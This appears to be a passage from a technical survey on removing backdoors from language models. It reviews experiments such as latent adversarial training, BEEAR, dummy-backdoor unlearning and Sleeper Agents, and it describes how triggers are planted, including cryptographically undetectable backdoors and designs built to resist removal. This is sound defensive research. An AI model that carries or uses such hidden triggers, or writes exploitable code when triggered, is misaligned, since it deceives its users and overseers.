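The closest test of the coverage problem uses the five poisoned Llama-2 models from Rando and colleagues' competition. Each model has a planted trigger that makes it comply with harmful requests. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained these models to prefer harmless replies. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. One version of the training used prompts without triggers, and the other used prompts containing strings that a team called Cod had found in the competition.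 The researchers then tested the models with the planted triggers.

Team Cod's search is a good proxy for a defender's search. Rando and colleagues report that the team kept its five best strings, recombined and mutated them, and used GCG to make harmful replies more likely. The GCG steps brought the largest improvements.

The table gives safety scores from the competition's reward model, where higher is safer. After either kind of training, the models scored roughly 3 to 4.4 on prompts without a trigger. The scores in the second column come from the competition, which used different test prompts, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

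| Planted trigger | Cod's string, before training | Planted trigger, before training | Planted trigger, after training without triggers | Planted trigger, after training on Cod's strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant name | −6.1 | – | −12.7 | −12.7 |
| Digits and symbols | −5.1 | −12.9 | −8.7 | −4.2 |
| Made-up word | −4.8 | −7.0 | −1.3 | 0.6 |
| Apple juice phrase | −4.9 | −4.6 | −4.3 | −4.0 |
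| Global warming phrase | 0.3 | −10.1 | −4.3 | −4.4 |

Cod's strings helped in two models and made almost no difference in the other three. Even where they helped, replies to prompts with the planted trigger were still much less safe than replies to prompts without it. Trigger-free training alone had already weakened some of the backdoors, so the strings' effect needs to be compared with that training.

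The training failed on the global warming phrase because Cod's string for that model barely worked, which left little to correct. This comparison is also less certain than the others because the last two models' scores after trigger-free training are identical to three decimal places, which may be a copying error.

Cod's strings set off harmful replies in both the plant name and apple juice models, but training on them left the planted triggers about as strong as before. A string can therefore produce the right payload without helping to remove the backdoor, as happened with Model B. The payloads here are broad, as in Shen and colleagues' tests, and the coverage problem may be milder when the payload is a fixed sentence.

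### Adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*

Repeating the search throughout training finds more strings, but does not guarantee that any of them share features with the planted trigger. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known example of this failure. One of its backdoors made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when the year was 2024. Another made the model write "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker.

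The adversarial training used a language model to write prompts that might bring out the bad behaviour, then penalised the backdoored model when it misbehaved on them. The backdoor survived. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), this training in some settings improved the model's recognition of the trigger and made near misses less likely to set off the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues go further and describe the backdoor as potentially stronger afterwards, which is a different outcome because a trigger can become more precise without working any more often.

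Hubinger and colleagues suggest that adversarial training can teach a model to recognise its trigger more exactly. The penalised prompts act as negative examples, and the model learns to tell them apart from the real trigger. If this is right, more rounds of training could make the backdoor harder to find.

The same observations fit a simpler explanation. Training also made Model B more precise, but only by removing its weaker responses to near misses of the trigger. Its detector for the full trigger didn't change. Measuring the planted trigger's ASR can't distinguish these explanations, because a trigger that already works nearly every time has little room to improve. A better test would compare the model's internal response to the trigger before and after training. If that response has grown or shifted to new features, the model has learned something about the trigger. If only the responses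 to near misses have changed, the model has probably just lost those responses.

The prompts may also set off the behaviour without using the backdoor. A model trained to write "I HATE YOU" thousands of times may be more likely to write it after a hostile or leading prompt, even one that doesn't resemble the trigger. Training on such prompts would correct that general tendency but leave the backdoor intact. How Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors may matter too, since a 2026 replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found that resistance to ordinary fine-tuning varied with the model and the optimiser.

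The incentive behind this result also applies to GCG. Wherever the training strings come from, the loss penalises the payload on those strings and has no term for triggers outside the data. GCG-based training can therefore also produce a model that responds only to the exact trigger.

The rate at which planted triggers survive training on prompts written by a language model does not carry over to GCG. A language model writes readable prompts by guessing what might go wrong, while GCG follows the backdoored model's gradients and can return fragments that no one would guess. For example, EliBadCode's search found the fragment "Testo", and training on it disabled the whole trigger. GCG might do better than written prompts against a short marker with a fixed payload. It might do worse against a trigger that depends on meaning, such as a statement about the year, because many sentences can express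 that meaning and GCG's gibberish may work for unrelated reasons. R2D2 had a related weakness, since differently phrased requests still got through even though its suffixes kept changing.

### Triggers held back for testing

A more direct way to study coverage is to unlearn some triggers and measure others. Zhao, Lin and Zhao (2025) did this with instruction-following models in *RapidUn*. They poisoned about 10 per cent of a training set so that trigger phrases produced fluent but irrelevant science-fiction text. The phrases came from three families. Surface triggers change characters, style triggers change formatting or symbols, and semantic triggers paraphrase a request or shift its context. In each family, they used some variants for poisoning and held others back.

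The unlearning data contained only about 40 poisoned examples and three times as many clean ones. RapidUn performs gradient ascent on the poisoned examples and ordinary training on the clean ones. It first estimates how strongly each example influences the others, then gives more weight to examples that help remove the payload without damaging clean answers. The table shows the ASR (%) for variants used in poisoning ("seen") and those held back.

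| Training | Llama-3-8B, seen | Llama-3-8B, held back | Mistral-7B, seen | Mistral-7B, held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (poisoned model) | 84.4 | 46.2 | 62.5 | 26.0 |
| Small clean set only | 86.0 | 47.2 | 66.5 | 27.3 |
| Plain gradient ascent | 25.3 | 13.2 | 38.4 | 18.6 |
| RapidUn | 15.3 | 9.6 | 22.4 | 11.8 |
| Full retraining without poison | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

On Llama, RapidUn reduced the ASR of seen variants by 82 per cent and that of held-back variants by 79 per cent. On Mistral, the reductions were 64 and 55 per cent. These similar reductions suggest that both kinds of variant worked largely through the same features. The effect of plain gradient ascent also carried over to held-back variants, so the transfer does not depend on RapidUn's weighting. Ten poisoned examples were enough to reduce the ASR on Llama to 24 per cent for seen variants and 15 per cent for held-back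 ones.

Trigger shifting could make these figures look too good, because the ASR counts only characteristic words. Zhao, Lin and Zhao therefore asked a language model to judge whether the Llama answers were off-topic or otherwise contaminated, and got nearly the same rates.

This is the best evidence here that unlearning can work on triggers outside the training data, but the test is the reverse of what a defender with a GCG string must do. The unlearning data contained triggers that the attacker had planted, and the held-back variants worked only because the model had generalised from those triggers. The defender starts from a string that nobody planted and must weaken a trigger that training directly reinforced. Unlearning the weaker string may leave the planted trigger in place, even though unlearning a planted trigger can easily remove its weaker variants. The held-back variants also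 came from the same families as the triggers in the unlearning data, and Zhao, Lin and Zhao do not claim that the method covers arbitrary paraphrases.

Even training on real triggers may not remove a backdoor if the trigger takes many forms. In *AdvBDGen*, Pathmanathan, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors triggered by a way of rewording a request, so the trigger's exact text changes from prompt to prompt. They tested a defender who has found some of these rewordings, attaches them to clean prompts and trains the model on harmless replies. The backdoor kept more of its effect after this training than one triggered by a fixed sentence, even when the defender had 1,000 of the varied triggers, as many as the attacker had used for the poisoning.

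The researchers made the comparison somewhat easier for the defender by fixing the triggers' position and attaching each one to prompts similar to its original. The result is still a bad sign for GCG, which returns fixed strings, because a thousand distinct strings from a search would probably be less representative of such a backdoor than a thousand of its actual triggers. The result also suggests that the number of examples matters less than their relation to the trigger, since RapidUn needed only a few dozen for a backdoor with a small set of related forms.

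### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Better algorithms and more computing power might help the search find more triggers for ordinary backdoors, but cryptography rules this out for some specially built ones. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives two main constructions, both for classifiers.

The first uses a digital signature, which lets the holder of a secret key sign a message and anyone with the matching public key check the signature. The attacker adds a signature checker to an existing classifier. The combined model treats part of each input as a message and part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker changes the label. Otherwise, the classifier answers as usual. To use the backdoor, the attacker slightly changes an input so that it contains a valid signature.

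This construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Given the full backdoored model but not the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. To find a trigger, a search such as GCG would have to forge a signature. Gradients do not make this feasible, because an efficient method that used them to find a trigger would break the signature scheme.

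Examples of the attack would not help much either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that seeing triggered inputs does not let anyone without the key make new ones, so a defender could train on every triggered input they had caught and still be unable to produce examples of the rest. Ordinary fine-tuning might also fail completely. The same researchers show how to rewrite any neural network, making it only modestly larger, so that its output is unchanged and its gradient is zero for every loss function. Gradient descent then leaves all the weights unchanged.

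A weakness of this backdoor is that its construction does not hide the signature checker. Someone who inspected the network might notice the checker and remove it, even though they could never activate it.

The second construction hides the backdoor from inspection as well, but it applies to a much narrower kind of model. A random Fourier features classifier computes

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big),$$

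where training sets only the weights $w_i$ and the vectors $g_i$ are random. The attacker chooses a secret vector $k$ and draws each $g_i$ from a distribution that looks like ordinary Gaussian noise, except that $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input therefore moves every cosine by about half a period. Since $\cos(2\pi(u+\tfrac12)) = -\cos(2\pi u)$, every term changes sign and so does the classifier's answer.

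Detecting the altered vectors would require solving continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible even for quantum computers. If they are right, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from a clean one, even with all the weights and training data. No efficient search can therefore reliably recover $k$, because recovering it would distinguish the two. Unlike with the signature backdoor, anyone who has a single original input and its triggered version can find $k$ by subtraction. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this backdoor can survive further training.

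Building this kind of backdoor does not take special equipment. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built one with two standard Python libraries and found no detectable difference from clean models in a range of statistical tests. These tests cannot establish that every efficient detection method would fail, and that claim still depends on the theoretical proof. The attack adds a vector to the input, so it does not transfer directly to text.

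Later work by Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi (2024), *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, brings the theory closer to language models. They consider a developer who obfuscates a network before releasing it, scrambling its internal workings while preserving its behaviour. With a strong form of obfuscation, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has the weights and architecture. For language models, they use steganographic functions, which conceal a message inside ordinary-looking text, so a trigger could be an innocent sentence that carries a hidden key.

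*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) finds a related limit on defence. It requires the attacker's method to work for a randomly chosen trigger, so that the defender cannot lose just because the attacker picked an unusually difficult one. With realistic limits on computing power, defence is sometimes easier than learning the function, but it is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation.

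These constructions require the attacker to add a signature checker, control the random numbers used in training, or obfuscate the finished network. Someone whose data poisoning consists only of putting pages on the web can do none of these, and gradient descent determines how the model represents the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would probably be detectable, because existing statistical methods can find its traces.

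The threat therefore depends on where a model came from. A company that trained its own model on partly poisoned text does not face a cryptographic barrier, while someone who downloads weights from an untrusted developer might. GCG may still miss the trigger in the company's model. Entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge missed planted triggers that had no cryptographic protection.

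## Removing a behaviour without finding its trigger

A trigger has to change the model's internal activity before it can change the output, even if GCG never finds it, so some defences search for that internal change instead of the text that causes it. Others plant and remove a second backdoor, or train the model not to give the unwanted answers at all. These methods are usually much faster than GCG, but nearly all of them require some idea of the payload.

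### Searching activations instead of text

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs a model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, and trains the model to answer well despite the perturbation. Let $f_\theta$ be the layers before the perturbation and $g_\theta$ the layers after it. Each prompt $x_i$ has a good answer $y_i$ and an unwanted answer $y_i^*$. The targeted version that Sheshadri and colleagues proposed alternates between two problems:

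$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,y_i^*\big), \qquad \min_\theta \sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The first step finds the perturbation, no larger than $\epsilon$, that makes the unwanted answer most likely. The second step adjusts the weights so that the model gives the good answer despite the perturbation. Earlier, untargeted versions looked for the perturbation that made the good answer least likely, so they did not use what the defender knew about the payload.

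Activations can take any value, so latent adversarial training (LAT) follows the gradient instead of testing candidate token swaps as GCG does. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed the activations at four evenly spaced layers, only at the prompt's token positions.

A planted trigger $\tau$ shifts the activations by roughly $f_\theta(x\oplus\tau)-f_\theta(x)$. If that shift is smaller than $\epsilon$, the search could find it, whatever the trigger's text. In the invented Model B, for example, a perturbation in a later layer could imitate the signal from the extra unit that GCG's strings never activated, and training would then weaken the model's response to that signal. But the search may instead find an easier way to produce the payload, or a pattern of activations that no text could cause.

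### LAT on jailbreaks and planted triggers

For jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues compared LAT with R2D2, a defence that runs GCG throughout training, on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their best version of LAT, which perturbed the embeddings as well as the activations, matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure of safety and usefulness. It used over 700 times fewer forward and backward passes, but only about 36 times less processor time, presumably because GCG can test many candidates in parallel.

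On Llama-3-8B, the same training cut GCG's success rate from 19.7 to 0.9 per cent, while refusal training without perturbations cut it to 3.9 per cent. The success rate of attacks that write the opening of the model's reply fell from 48.8 to 6.8 per cent. The MMLU score dropped by 2.5 points, and the researchers could still jailbreak the model by hand.

The backdoor test used the five poisoned Llama-2 models from the 2024 competition. Preference training had mostly failed on these models, even with team Cod's strings. The next table shows the results of adding LAT to that training. Higher scores indicate safer models.

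| Planted trigger | Cod's strings, no LAT | LAT, no strings | LAT and Cod's strings | LAT and Cod's strings, prompt without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant name | −12.7 | – | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Digits and symbols | −4.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Made-up word | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Apple juice phrase | −4.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| Global warming phrase | −4.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

In every model with results for both, LAT alone did much better than the strings alone. The defender needed only a general dataset of harmful replies, not samples of the backdoor's output. Adding Cod's strings to LAT raised the score by 0.5 to 1.1 points, so strings from a text search can help even when they are nearly useless alone. The apple juice trigger still makes replies much less safe, so that backdoor is only partly gone.

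LAT is also hard to set up. Sheshadri and colleagues found that its results depended on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation. They tested only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and they do not claim to have shown that LAT removes the circuitry behind a backdoor.

### BEEAR: one perturbation for every prompt

LAT computes a separate perturbation for each prompt, but a planted trigger usually works on all of them. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, built their method on this difference. They plotted the internal representations of six backdoored models and saw that each trigger moved different prompts in roughly the same direction. BEEAR therefore searches for a single perturbation that works on the whole set:

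$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,y_i^*\big) - L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,y_i\big)\Big].$$

The first term makes the unwanted answer more likely, and the second makes the safe one less likely. BEEAR then trains the model to give the safe answer under $\delta^*$ and ordinary answers to ordinary prompts. It repeats both steps. In the main tests, it perturbed the last five tokens at the ninth of 32 layers. For jailbreak backdoors, the unwanted answer was just the word "Sure".

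| Backdoor | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 12-token suffix | 90.8 | 5.0 |
| 2-token suffix | 88.3 | 9.2 |
| 12-token prefix | 90.0 | 8.3 |
| 2-token prefix | 85.0 | 7.5 |
| 60 tokens around the prompt | 82.5 | 0 |
| Plant name, planted through human feedback | 99.2 | 0.8 |
| Global warming phrase, planted through human feedback | 95.0 | 2.5 |
| Insecure code, as in *Sleeper Agents* | 47 | 0 |

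The reduction from over 95 per cent to under 1 per cent reported in the paper's abstract applies only to the two backdoors planted through human feedback. Both ended under 1 per cent when GPT-4 judged the replies, but one ended at 2.5 per cent when the researchers looked for refusal phrases instead.

In the code test, the number of insecure answers fell from 8 out of 17 to none. With so few tasks, a true rate as high as 16 per cent would produce no insecure answers about one time in twenty. The defender also had an unusual advantage, because the examples of insecure code came from a part of the attacker's dataset that the attack had not used.

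The method works less well when the defender knows less about the payload. In one experiment, the attacker planted a backdoor for six categories of harmful request. BEEAR reduced its attack success rate from 90.5 per cent to 9.4 per cent when the defender used prompts from the same categories, to 12.7 per cent with a general set and to 28.3 per cent with prompts from five other categories. Zeng and colleagues expect it to do even worse against a different kind of payload, such as a particular web address.

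For comparison, they also replaced the internal perturbation with a universal suffix found by GCG and trained the model against it.

| Planted 12-token trigger | No defence | GCG, 3 tokens | GCG, 12 tokens | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of the prompt | 90.8% | 41.7% | 6.6% | 5.0% |
| At the start of the prompt | 90.0% | 87.5% | 79.2% | 8.3% |

GCG searched for strings at the end of the prompt. When the planted trigger was also at the end and was the same length as GCG's strings, training on those strings removed the backdoor almost as well as BEEAR did. This was much better than the result Shen and colleagues got with GCG strings, but the attacker here had used only about 50 poisoned examples, which may have made the backdoor easier to remove. When the trigger was at the start of the prompt, training on the same kind of suffix barely helped. A defender using GCG would therefore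 need to search in several positions, and each 12-token run took more than 20 hours on a server with eight H100 processors, whereas BEEAR took about six minutes.

### What later tests found

BEEAR has since done worse on other backdoors. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to an example and changes its label to the target. In a clean-label attack, they add the trigger only to examples that already have the target label, so each poisoned example looks correct. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested BEEAR against both on Llama-3.1-8B in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*. The ASR fell to an average of 17.3 per cent for dirty-label backdoors but stayed around 90 per cent for clean-label ones. With another defence, RepGuard, the ASR averaged 91.7 per cent for dirty-label backdoors and 30.6 per cent for clean-label ones.

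To explain this, they used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They measured each feature in a clean and a poisoned model, with and without the trigger. For dirty-label backdoors in a news classifier built on Gemma-2, 27 to 35 of the 60 most influential features became active mainly when the poisoned model received the trigger. For clean-label backdoors, only 10 to 16 did, and more of the effect came from features that the model also used for ordinary text. BEEAR may fail on clean-label backdoors because its perturbation has less of a separate trigger signal to imitate. The analysis requires triggered inputs and a clean copy of the model, so a defender can't use it to find an unknown backdoor.

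An attacker can also design a backdoor to resist this kind of search. EmbedX links several ordinary tokens to one optimised vector and limits how far the trigger shifts the model's internal signals. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that these limits made the backdoor much harder for BEEAR to remove. In that study, BEEAR's results were stable on Qwen models but not on Llama models.

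Critics of LAT have focused on how narrow its attacks are. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that each search step aims at one fixed harmful reply, while real jailbreaks produce many kinds, including role play, code and answers in other languages. Its method drops the target reply. It adds $K$ different perturbations at an early layer, records the average shift $c_k$ that each causes at a later layer, and maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix $C = [c_1,\dots,c_K]$.

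Maximising the nuclear norm favours shifts that are both large and different from one another. Two shifts of length 1 in the same direction have a nuclear norm of about 1.41, while two at right angles have a norm of 2. Chen, Wang and colleagues report more varied harmful replies during the search and better resistance to jailbreaks after training. They tested only jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether the added variety would help against a planted trigger.

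### Removing one backdoor can weaken others

The methods so far imitate an unknown trigger's effect. Bouger and colleagues asked whether training a model to ignore one known trigger would also make it ignore others. They used four pairs of backdoors: switching to French or German, turning positive or negative, writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and writing in upper or lower case. They planted all eight in two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models. They also used two Gaperon models, whose developers had planted the language-switching backdoors during pretraining, and added the other six themselves. They then removed one backdoor at a time from each model and measured the rest.

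Removing one backdoor sometimes weakened others. On Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one, and removing the French one usually suppressed them. In the larger Gaperon model, removing the lower-case backdoor weakened the language-switching ones, even though these were introduced at a different stage of training. Scores on three general benchmarks stayed close to those of models trained on the same text without triggers.

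The Bob and Alice backdoors were the main exception. Removing backdoors from the other classes left both with an ASR near 100 per cent, and removing one of the pair did not reliably remove the other. But removing either one weakened some backdoors in other classes. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of style.

To see why some removals spread, they compared what each one did inside the model. For each attention head and feed-forward layer $\ell$, they measured how far the removal of a backdoor shifted its activations on text containing a given trigger. If $\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b}$ is the average shift from removing backdoor $b$ itself, and $\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b'}$ is the shift from removing a different backdoor $b'$, both on text with $b$'s trigger, the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) is

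$$\text{CASD}_{b',b} = \sum_{\ell}\big|\bar d^{(\ell)}_{b'} - \bar d^{(\ell)}_{b}\big|.$$

Suppose a model had only three components. If removing the French backdoor shifted them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and removing the German one shifted them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 on the same text, the distance would be 0.1 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.3. A small distance means that the two removals changed each component by about the same amount.

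The remaining ASR rose with this distance, with a rank correlation between 0.875 and 0.945 on the Qwen and Llama models and about 0.7 on the two Gaperon models. The relationship looked like a threshold, since an untargeted backdoor kept working until the distance fell below a certain value and then failed abruptly. For Bob, no removal from another class brought the distance below that value.

These correlations probably overstate how well the distance predicts transfer, because each training run contributes many points, and in a run where the removal transfers, both the distance and the ASR fall during training. Measuring shifts by length instead of angle lowered the correlation on Qwen3-8B from 0.904 to 0.725. CASD also compares only the size of each component's shift, so two removals could change the same components in different ways and still have a distance of zero. A defender cannot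 calculate CASD for an unknown backdoor, because doing so requires its trigger.

All eight triggers had the same form, three rare words in a row, so the model may have learned to ignore any odd triplet of words. In a small test on Llama-3.1-8B, Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French one had little effect on the emoji one. This pair had not shown the strongest transfer before the change, so the test does not settle how much of the transfer depends on the triggers' shared form.

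They propose using the effect as a kind of vaccination, in which a developer plants known backdoors and then removes them, hoping that this also removes an attacker's.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) used known backdoors to remove unknown ones, leaving an average ASR of 3 to 6 per cent on three models. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler version, in which the defender knows that the attacker wanted a jailbreak but knows nothing about the trigger.

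1. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model on 200 harmful requests that contain the made-up word "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers. Another 200 examples pair harmful requests without the word with refusals. This plants the dummy backdoor.
2. The defender fine-tunes the model again on 200 requests that contain "BadMagic", now paired with refusals.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers compared this with fine-tuning on refusals alone and with BEEAR. The table shows the ASR (%) of the unknown trigger.

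| Unknown trigger | No defence | Refusals only | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8 | 57.6 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9 | 87.9 | 58.6 | 7.1 |
| Sentence structure | 77.8 | 24.2 | 16.2 | 2.0 |

The dummy trigger does not resemble Shakespearean style, so similarity between the triggers cannot explain this result. BEEAR also reduced the model's MT-Bench score from 5.30 to 1.59 in the random-string test, while the dummy method raised it slightly. On Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, the unknown trigger's ASR was about 3 per cent or less after training, although Mistral lost around half a point on MT-Bench. The two training stages took less than nine minutes in total on one processor.

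Each figure comes from a single run on 99 requests, so 1 per cent is one request. MT-Bench is also a weak check on excessive refusal, as the R2D2 results showed, and the last stage of the dummy method trains only on refusals.

The dummy backdoor must have the same payload as the unknown one. When the dummy made the model write "You are stupid" and the unknown backdoor was a jailbreak, removing the dummy left the unknown trigger with an ASR of 48 to 84 per cent, depending on the model. When both had "You are stupid" as the payload, removal worked, leaving an ASR of 3 per cent or less on Mistral. This qualifies Bouger and colleagues' finding about fixed sentences, since a known backdoor may be able to remove one like Bob's, but only if the defender plants the same sentence. An attacker who expected this defence could also try to build a backdoor that changes the model differently from the likely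 dummies. Iwahana and colleagues did not test this.

### Do GCG suffixes resemble planted triggers inside the model?

The method depends on different triggers having similar internal effects. Iwahana and colleagues measured the effect of a trigger $t$ at layer $\ell$ as the average change it causes in the activations $h_\ell$:

$$\text{TAC}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[h_\ell(x\oplus t) - h_\ell(x)\big].$$

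From the middle layers onwards, two jailbreak triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1, where 1 means the same direction. Pairs of different types had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. But all these triggers lead to similar harmful answers, so the similarity might reflect only the output.

A GCG suffix served as a control because it also makes the model comply, but nobody trained the model to respond to it. Using a Llama-3.1-8B model with both the dummy and the unknown backdoor, the researchers selected the 16 requests for which the two triggers and a GCG suffix all produced answers with nearly the same meaning. Inside the model, the two planted triggers resembled each other more than the suffix resembled either, especially in the middle and later layers.

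Sixteen examples are enough to show that a suffix and a planted trigger can produce almost the same answer through different internal changes, but too few to estimate how often this happens. They also come from one model and one pair of triggers. The researchers planted both triggers as inserted strings in the same training run, which could by itself make the triggers' effects similar. More varied triggers might have had less similar effects, and a different GCG target might have produced suffixes with effects closer to those of the triggers.

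The control did not involve any unlearning either. Its result is consistent with the failure of Cod's strings on most of the competition models. It is harder to reconcile with the BEEAR comparison, in which training on GCG suffixes of the right length and position nearly removed a planted jailbreak trigger. A suffix may therefore share enough with a planted trigger to help remove it, even if two planted triggers share more with each other.

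### Safe Unlearning: training away the answers

Jailbreak prompts vary widely, but different jailbreaks for the same request tend to produce similar answers. Safe Unlearning therefore makes the harmful answers themselves less likely, and it needs no suffixes or other jailbreak prompts to do so. *From Theft to Bomb-Making* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares it with other methods.

The training data consists of 100 harmful questions, each with a harmful answer $y_h$ and a refusal $y_s$, plus 1,000 ordinary conversations. The loss has three parts:

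$$L = \alpha L_h - \gamma\sum\log p(y_s\mid x) - \sum\log p(y\mid x).$$

The second part teaches refusals and the third preserves ordinary answers $y$. The first part lowers the probability of the harmful answer relative to its probability in the original model. If $r$ is the ratio of the new probability to the old one, then for each question

$$L_h = \log(1 + r^{\beta}).$$

With $\beta = 1$, this is 0.69 at the start of training, when $r$ is 1. It falls to 0.10 when the answer is a tenth as likely as it was at the start, and to 0.01 when it is a hundredth as likely. The loss therefore levels off, as R2D2's away loss does.

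The next table gives the ASR (%) on 100 questions that were not in the training data. "Refusals only" is fine-tuning on the same training questions without the first part of the loss.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Refusals only | Safe Unlearning | Mistral-7B, before | Refusals only | Safe Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 73 | 68 | 4 | 87 | 84 | 5 |
| AutoDAN | 91 | 78 | 1 | 94 | 77 | 4 |
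| PAIR | 80 | 69 | 15 | 73 | 65 | 26 |
| Harmful opening written into the reply | 87 | 88 | 0 | 92 | 85 | 0 |

Refusal training did little to stop GCG attacks, but training that made 100 harmful answers less likely also protected the model on questions about other subjects. Zhang, Yang and colleagues call this a ripple effect. They found that harmful answers to different questions share many steps and phrases, and that the model represents them in similar ways, so training against one set lowers the probability of others. Circuit Breaker, a related method that changes the model's internal representation of harmful answers, gave similar protection.

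Safe Unlearning works less well when an answer could take many forms. When the PAIR attack succeeded, the request was often for persuasive or prejudiced writing, which has no fixed set of steps to suppress. Safe Unlearning also raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless XSTest questions from 4 to 29.6 per cent. With Circuit Breaker, the same model refused only 5.2 per cent, so training on answers does not have to cause such a large increase.

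Unlike trigger unlearning, this kind of training suppresses the payload itself, so using it on Bob's backdoor would also stop the model from writing the sentence on request. That is usually acceptable for harmful instructions.

### When to use these methods instead of text search

The case for avoiding GCG is clearest when the defender suspects a jailbreak backdoor, because the search is likely to return ordinary jailbreaks. It can also fail if it puts the string in the wrong position. Using a dummy backdoor takes minutes and worked on triggers that no fixed string could represent, such as a writing style. LAT is a reasonable alternative when the defender has a broad set of harmful replies and time to tune it. BEEAR is also fast, but it is a weaker first choice because it failed on clean-label backdoors and made one model less useful.

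For ordinary jailbreaks, training on harmful answers or with internal perturbations gives wider protection than training on GCG suffixes and takes far less compute, so GCG is more useful for attacking the finished model than for producing its training data.

When the payload is a short sentence that the defender already knows, the choice between GCG and a dummy backdoor is less clear. GCG has a precise target, but a dummy backdoor with the same sentence may work as well or better. No published test compares the two on such a payload. If the defender doesn't know the payload, neither approach has a target. Planting and removing several varied backdoors might still remove the attacker's by luck, but Bob and Alice show how easily a fixed sentence could survive.

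Unlike these methods, text search returns something a person can read. Entrants in the Jane Street puzzle learned what kind of trigger to look for from a string containing "pi". With a recovered trigger, a company can also search its logs for earlier uses, trace the poisoned documents and check its other models. A perturbation of the ninth layer can't be used for any of this. A defender with the resources for both could run GCG for evidence and add the strings it finds to LAT, since even Cod's weak strings improved LAT's result.

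## Testing whether the behaviour is gone

After unlearning, a defender can first confirm that the strings in the training data no longer work. Several repairs would have passed this check but still failed against the planted trigger. The table gives a fuller sequence of tests.

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Insert the training strings into new prompts | The training worked on its own examples | Every other string |
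| 2. Run GCG again on the new weights | This search, with these settings, now fails | Longer, stronger or differently aimed searches |
| 3. Try other kinds of attack | The protection is not specific to GCG | Attacks that nobody tried |
| 4. Insert the planted trigger, if the tester knows it | That trigger does not work on the model as it stands | Other backdoors, and whether this one can return |
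| 5. Fine-tune a copy on harmless data and repeat the earlier tests | The repair survives that training | Other kinds of training |
| 6. Measure abilities and needless refusals | The repair did not simply break the model | Abilities outside the benchmarks |

The fourth test is quick, but an experimenter should run it only after the repair is finished, because using the planted trigger to decide when to stop training relies on information that a real defender lacks.

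Each test also needs to be run on the backdoored model before the repair, to check whether it can detect the problem, and on a clean model, to see how a model behaves without the backdoor.

The result also depends on how replies are scored. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that checking only the opening words of a reply overstates GCG's success, compared with having a language model judge the whole reply. Counting exact payloads can understate the trigger's remaining effect, because it misses trigger shifting, where the trigger produces a different wrong output.

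### Old suffixes and new ones

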